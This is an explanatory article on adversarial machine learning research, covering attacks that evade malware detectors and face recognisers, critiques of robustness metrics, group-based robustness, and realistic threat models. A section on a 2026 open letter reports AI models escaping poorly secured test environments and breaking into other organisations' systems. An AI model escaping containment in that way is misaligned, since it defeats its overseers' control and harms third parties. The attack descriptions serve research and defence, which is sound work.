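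Attackers can also succeed with less information. The black-box attacker in *Malware Makeover* saw the detector's estimate of how likely a program was to be malicious. The attacker in *REPLICANT* (2026) sees only the verdict and uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to work out which changes to make and when to query the detector. This attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average against seven Android detectors. Training on it also gave more general robustness than training on earlier attacks.

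These gains weaken the claim that malware detectors are fragile. In 2021 Bauer and his co-authors thought adversarial training took too much computation to be practical. Three years later they had a detector that withstood at least 83% of attempts by each of the known attacks they tried. The tests were demanding because the attacker knew the hardened detector's internals and tailored each disguise to it. By comparison, the detector of adversarial eyeglasses had caught every attack until the team designed glasses to fool it.

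But the attacker could use only kinds of change that predated the defence. An adaptive attacker who can't get past a detector with one kind will try another, as *Malware Makeover* had warned, and the test with unfamiliar changes suggests that this would often work. A defender can retrain the detector once the new kind is known, and more efficient training makes that quicker. The detector remains vulnerable until then, which is when a second method of detection would be most useful.

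### The 2026 open letter

In October 2026 Bauer was one of 420 people who signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. The signatories were responding to incidents in which organisations' AI models got out of poorly secured test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. They want more research on making models behave predictably and, in the meantime, stronger containment, citing "our currently limited ability to predict" that a model's actions will not cause a security failure.

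The letter recommends that organisations working with AI models capable of cyberattacks at first keep them disconnected from the internet by default. It also calls for an international body to set standards for containment that allows more access, and for mandatory reporting of containment failures, with the reports eventually made public. Bauer signed the letter, which shows agreement with these recommendations but not authorship.

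The letter does not mention malware detectors, so any connection with the group's papers is a matter of interpretation. Both can be read as favoring a safeguard that doesn't depend on a learned system behaving well, since nobody can guarantee how it will behave. But in the malware papers a person deliberately deceives a detector, while in the letter's incidents the AI model itself broke into other systems. Adding a second detection method is also a weaker safeguard than disconnecting a model, because it only gives an attacker one more thing to evade, while disconnection cuts off the model's route to outside systems over the internet.

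## What robustness scores measure and what they miss

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate and a network's robustness by the share of attacks it withstands. In the lecture, Bauer gave an example of how little anyone can conclude from such a number alone. If a pair of adversarial glasses fools a face recogniser in 90% of video frames, his slide puts the wearer's chance of defeating a laptop's face logon at 100% and of going unrecognised at a political protest at 0%.

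The person at the laptop needs the glasses to work once, while the protester needs them never to fail. If each frame were independent of the others, at least one of three logon attempts would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.1³ = 0.999

and the protester would escape recognition in all of 50 frames with a probability of

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%.

Real frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose and lighting, so glasses that fail in one will probably fail in the next. In the extreme case, where the glasses work in every frame or in none, both people would have a 90% chance of success. But a protester may walk past cameras for hours, at many angles and in far more than 50 frames, so a figure near zero is reasonable for the protester. Bauer called the pessimism about protesters "unhappy speculation".

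The 90% also doesn't show which mistake the network makes. The attacker in the laptop example has to impersonate someone, while the protester only has to dodge recognition. Dodging was much easier in the eyeglass experiments, so the same glasses would probably not score 90% at both.

### Limits on the size of a change

Scores for image classifiers also depend on how far the attacker may alter the picture. The usual limit is an Lp-norm. If *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the changes to a picture's pixel values, the size of the whole change is

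L*p*(*r*) = ( |*r*₁|ᵖ + |*r*₂|ᵖ + … + |*r*ₙ|ᵖ )^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 2, the L*p* distance is ordinary straight-line distance. L0, the number of values changed, and L∞, the size of the largest single change, are also common. If an attacker changes four values by 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0, then L0 is 2, L2 is 0.5 and L∞ is 0.4. Researchers pick a threshold, search for adversarial examples within it, and report the share of test pictures for which the search fails.

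The threshold stands in for human judgement, on the assumption that people won't see much difference between two pictures that are numerically close. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued that closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. Closeness isn't necessary because slightly rotating or shifting a picture changes almost every pixel. In two examples they took from earlier work, such movements changed at least 3,010 of a picture's 3,072 values, and the pictures still looked much the same.

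To show that closeness isn't sufficient, the team asked 399 people in the United States to label small pictures with one of ten labels. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures altered to fool only a neural network, and a third saw pictures altered by about the same amount but designed to fool people too. For the L0 test, a member of the team made the third group's pictures by hand in a photo editor. The table shows how often each group chose the original label.

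| Norm | Pictures | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | Animals and vehicles | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | Animals and vehicles | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the most convincing. The hand-edited digits differed from the originals in only 4.5% of their pixels, or about 35 pixels, which is enough for an extra pen stroke. The attack on the network had changed slightly more.

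The other two results depend on generous thresholds. The team allowed an L2 distance of 6 and an L∞ distance of 0.1. They chose the L2 threshold themselves because they had found no published limit on what people fail to notice. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Bauer co-wrote, followed other researchers in using an L2 distance of 0.5 and an L∞ distance of about 0.03 for pictures of similar size. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter acknowledged that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. But lower thresholds don't help with the rotated pictures, because they exclude even more changes that people would overlook.

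These two failures distort a score in opposite directions. If an edit within the threshold really does turn a 3 into an 8, a network that classifies the image as an 8 is right but is scored as fooled, so the score understates its robustness. The score overstates robustness if the threshold excludes a slight rotation that would have fooled the network.

Replacing the norm with a better formula is hard. Sharif and colleagues tried structural similarity, a measure designed to match human perception, on a photograph in which they had swapped two actors' faces. The swapped version scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original, while a copy with some added noise scored 0.87. The team therefore recommended testing with people as well as with formulas.

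Norms are still common. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang observe in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp-Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that researchers typically choose one without systematically studying how the choice affects what the changes look like.

### Group-based robustness

A robustness score also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Most papers use only two measures, untargeted robustness (the share of untargeted attacks that fail) and targeted robustness (the share of targeted attacks that fail). Lin and colleagues describe attackers whose aims fit neither measure.

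In one scenario, students try to get past a face-recognition check to open files that only their instructors may see. They succeed if the system mistakes them for any instructor, but not if it mistakes them for another student. In another, an attacker alters speed-limit signs to make self-driving cars brake suddenly. The attack succeeds if the car mistakes the sign for one that orders an immediate stop, or for a speed limit no more than half the real one. In the third, a bank vault opens only when the system recognises three different members of staff, so a gang of burglars must impersonate three different people.

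Lin and colleagues define robustness for all these cases with a game, in the style of definitions in cryptography:

1. The environment draws a set *X* of inputs, such as photographs of the burglars.
2. The attacker picks inputs *x* from *X* and returns an altered version *x*′ of each.
3. Each pair gives a result (true class of *x*, label the network gives *x*′). Call the set of all these results *M*.
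4. The attacker wins if *M* is on a list *I* of acceptable outcomes and every *x*′ is close enough to its *x*, according to a test Π.

Group-based robustness is the probability that the attacker loses:

Rob = 1 − P( *M* ∈ *I* and Π(*x*, *x*′) = 1 for every pair )

The list *I* determines which kind of robustness the formula measures. The formula gives untargeted robustness if the list contains every possible single mistake, and targeted robustness if it contains only mistakes that end in one chosen class. In the student example, the list contains every pairing of a student with an instructor. In the vault example, each entry is a set of impersonations that together cover enough different members of staff.

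Untargeted and average targeted robustness scores can differ widely for the same network. Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes and, for any picture, attacks can make it choose only two of the nine wrong classes. An attacker can always cause a mistake, so untargeted robustness is 0%. An attacker aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class fails seven times in nine, so average targeted robustness is 78%. Another attacker might need any one of three particular classes. This attacker always succeeds if the three include a class that attacks can produce, so the 78% greatly overstates the network's security. Otherwise, the attacker always fails, and the 0% greatly understates it.

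The joint paper says that existing metrics "do not accurately measure" a network's resistance in these scenarios, which could mean that they overstate it or understate it. Bauer's lecture slides do not use the word "overstate". The closest the group comes is in the slides for a talk on the paper, where Lin and colleagues write that defences previously believed stronger "might be weaker by new metric".

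### How much the new score adds

To test whether the difference matters in practice, Lin and colleagues adversarially trained networks of several designs to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign. For each combination of design and norm, they trained 100 copies that differed only in their random starting values. Within each set of copies, group-based robustness was at most weakly correlated with accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness, with coefficients between −0.4 and 0.4.

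This result shows only that the standard scores are a poor guide for choosing among near-identical networks. Copies of one network tend to have similar standard scores, and correlations are usually weak when one of the quantities barely varies. The scores may still help to tell a hardened network from an unprotected one, since that difference is much larger. In the team's tests on photographs of 60 people, adversarial training raised untargeted robustness against digital eyeglasses from 9% to 45%.

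The face tests give better evidence for the new metric. The team randomly divided people into attackers and targets many times, and a single network's group-based robustness varied widely with the division. Some standard scores fell outside the full range of these results. The team found a similar pattern with a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object, which they used in place of a large face recogniser because they could neither find nor train a well-defended one.

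Measuring group-based robustness can be slow. The thorough method attacks each acceptable class in turn, which took 846 seconds for a batch of 64 faces with 50 possible targets. Lin and colleagues' shortcut pushes the picture towards whichever acceptable class the network currently ranks highest, which took 15 seconds. However, their two fast methods sometimes succeeded only 30% as often as the thorough one on faces, so a defender who used them to score a network could conclude that it was much safer than it is.

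For the vault, the team estimated which burglar could most easily pass for which employee and tried the most likely pairs first. The best strategy needed up to 99% fewer attempts than random guessing with the stand-in objects, but only 51–88% fewer with real faces. Needing fewer attempts matters if a few failures set off an alarm.

Lin and colleagues also used the new definition to design a defence. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to label every altered picture correctly, but it doesn't matter to a bank if its camera mistakes one burglar for another. They therefore trained the network to recognise everyone in unaltered pictures but, in altered ones, only to avoid labelling burglars as staff. They tested this on four random selections of five burglars and five employees. In the best case, robustness rose from 25% to 89%.

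That comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the newer defence had an extra round of training. Giving the older defence the same extra round brought it to 31%, which makes the improvement about 2.9-fold. In the weakest of the four cases, robustness rose only from 73% to 84%. Average accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 98–99%.

The defence also requires the defender to know who the attackers are. The network learned from labelled photographs of the "burglars". A university would have such photographs of its students, but a bank would rarely have them of a gang. A change of staff might also require retraining.

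A better definition of the attacker's aim also does not make the rest of the threat model realistic. In the traffic-sign tests, the attacker could change every pixel of the image slightly, up to a norm limit. An attacker at the roadside cannot do that, so these tests would not pass Bauer's own checklist for physical attacks.

### Easier ways to attack

Researchers outside the group have made a similar criticism of norm-based scores and taken it further. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which assumed that the attacker is given a random picture and can change it only within a norm limit. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes to a picture they had not chosen, and found no compelling example. They also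 point out that knocking over a stop sign would be easier than subtly altering it to confuse a self-driving car, which is a common motivating example.

The same test can be applied to the eyeglasses in the 2016 paper, which included a scenario where someone must impersonate a particular person to get past a checkpoint. Gilmer and colleagues argue that such an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool the guard as well as the camera. The guard might also compare the person's face with a photograph of whoever the system identified. Bauer would fail that check if he wore the glasses that made the system identify him as Malkovich.

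This is a serious objection to impersonation while a guard is watching, where Bauer's requirement that nobody notice the attack is too weak. The objection is weaker against dodging. Gilmer and colleagues themselves describe a plausible case in which banned people try to enter a building monitored by cameras, while guards who don't know their faces watch for suspicious behaviour. Glasses that stop the camera from recognising someone would help that attacker, provided the guards found the glasses ordinary.

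The best-documented theft of this kind supports the view that attackers choose easier methods. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. The thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to obtain $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards around the recogniser, such as fingerprints or in-person registration, rather than a more robust network.

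They also offer a rough formula for when robustness is worth its cost. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every error costs the same and training is free, the two models break even when

*z* = *A* × *p*

With 95% accuracy and one attack in every hundred inputs, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This threshold assumes that all errors are equally costly, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, since a successful fraud can cost far more than an error on an ordinary input. By the same formula, robustness is easier to justify when it reduces accuracy only slightly. The best hardened malware detector from Bauer's group caught as much ordinary malware as the unprotected one, so its main drawback was the training it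 required.

Bauer's group is most open to criticism for how much it assumes its attackers know. Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion generally impractical for an average company, because someone with that much access probably has easier ways to do harm. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, recruited in 2023, about how much access outsiders had to their systems. They compared how many queries published black-box attacks need with how many these systems allow. They concluded that AI security research "is not based on practical settings", but added, "We could have been doing worse." An earlier version, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), suggests that practitioners may worry little about attacks because outsiders have little access to their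 models.

Malware detection is an exception. Antivirus companies sell their products to anyone, so an attacker can buy a copy and take it apart. Raff and colleagues describe how this happened to Cylance, whose detector could be fooled with text copied from its own list of trusted software. They consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in that case, and also recommend it for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. But even for malware, they note, attackers can hide a program's contents with widely available packing tools instead of using machine learning to design an attack.

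### What simple benchmarks are good for

An unrealistic benchmark can still be useful, because when every team uses the same pictures and norm limit, others can repeat the test and compare defences directly. Gilmer and colleagues report that later researchers showed 18 defences to be weaker than first claimed. They rightly see these reversals as evidence that the standard score is hard to measure, but clear common rules also made the errors easier to find. Other researchers could check much less of a score designed for one bank's staff and one gang of burglars.

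Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, had helped introduce norm-limited examples as a toy problem, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought this mostly had not happened. In a note to the paper, Goodfellow still defended research on small changes as basic science that may later help security. Raff and colleagues similarly defend "lab" threat models because they help explain what networks learn and why, although they don't expect such work to improve real deployments directly.

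Bauer's own publications partly support this defence. Lin and colleagues used standard image datasets and norm-bounded attacks to test group-based robustness, and malware detectors became more robust after training on files that no attacker could use. The objection applies when someone uses a laboratory score to judge how safe a particular system is. To judge that, researchers need to test the system, together with any guards, passwords or alarms that protect it, against the people likely to attack it.

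### The Cyber Autonomy Arena

Bauer is now working on a shared benchmark based on realistic tests. He and Vyas Sekar, another Carnegie Mellon security researcher, direct CyLab's Cyber Autonomy Initiative, which studies AI systems that attack and defend computer networks. According to CyLab (2026), the initiative plans a Cyber Autonomy Arena, a platform where researchers could run complete attack and defence systems against each other under realistic conditions. Outside groups would contribute attacks, defences, models and data. CyLab expects the technology to be open source and describes the platform as vendor-neutral. Amazon is a founding sponsor of the initiative.

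Bauer and Sekar explain the need for such tests in *Using AI to Defend Against Cyber Threats*, an article for Carnegie Mellon University. They argue that the systems protecting power, water and other critical infrastructure assume a "human attacker", so they rely on hand-written rules and human responders. They cite two CyLab studies. In one, AI systems carried out multistage attacks on realistic networks within minutes, for a few tens of dollars. In the other, deceptive defences slowed most AI attackers and helped defeat them. Bauer and Sekar call for investment in autonomous defences and for realistic testbeds, and say that CyLab researchers are creating public leaderboards.

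Bauer has long asked what an attacker can do, and here he applies that question to a new kind of attacker. The threat model should include speed and cost, because a defence that relies on a person reading an alert may fail against an attack that finishes in minutes. Bauer and Sekar are also arguing for investment in the kind of research they direct, so their article is a case for building the testbeds, not independent evidence that the results will predict real attacks.

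The leaderboards could have the same problem as the 90% score. A defence might rank first overall because it stops most attackers from stealing files, yet do little against one who wants to shut down a water pump. CyLab wants the Arena to show which methods work, under which conditions and why. To do that, it would need to publish separate results for different attackers and networks.
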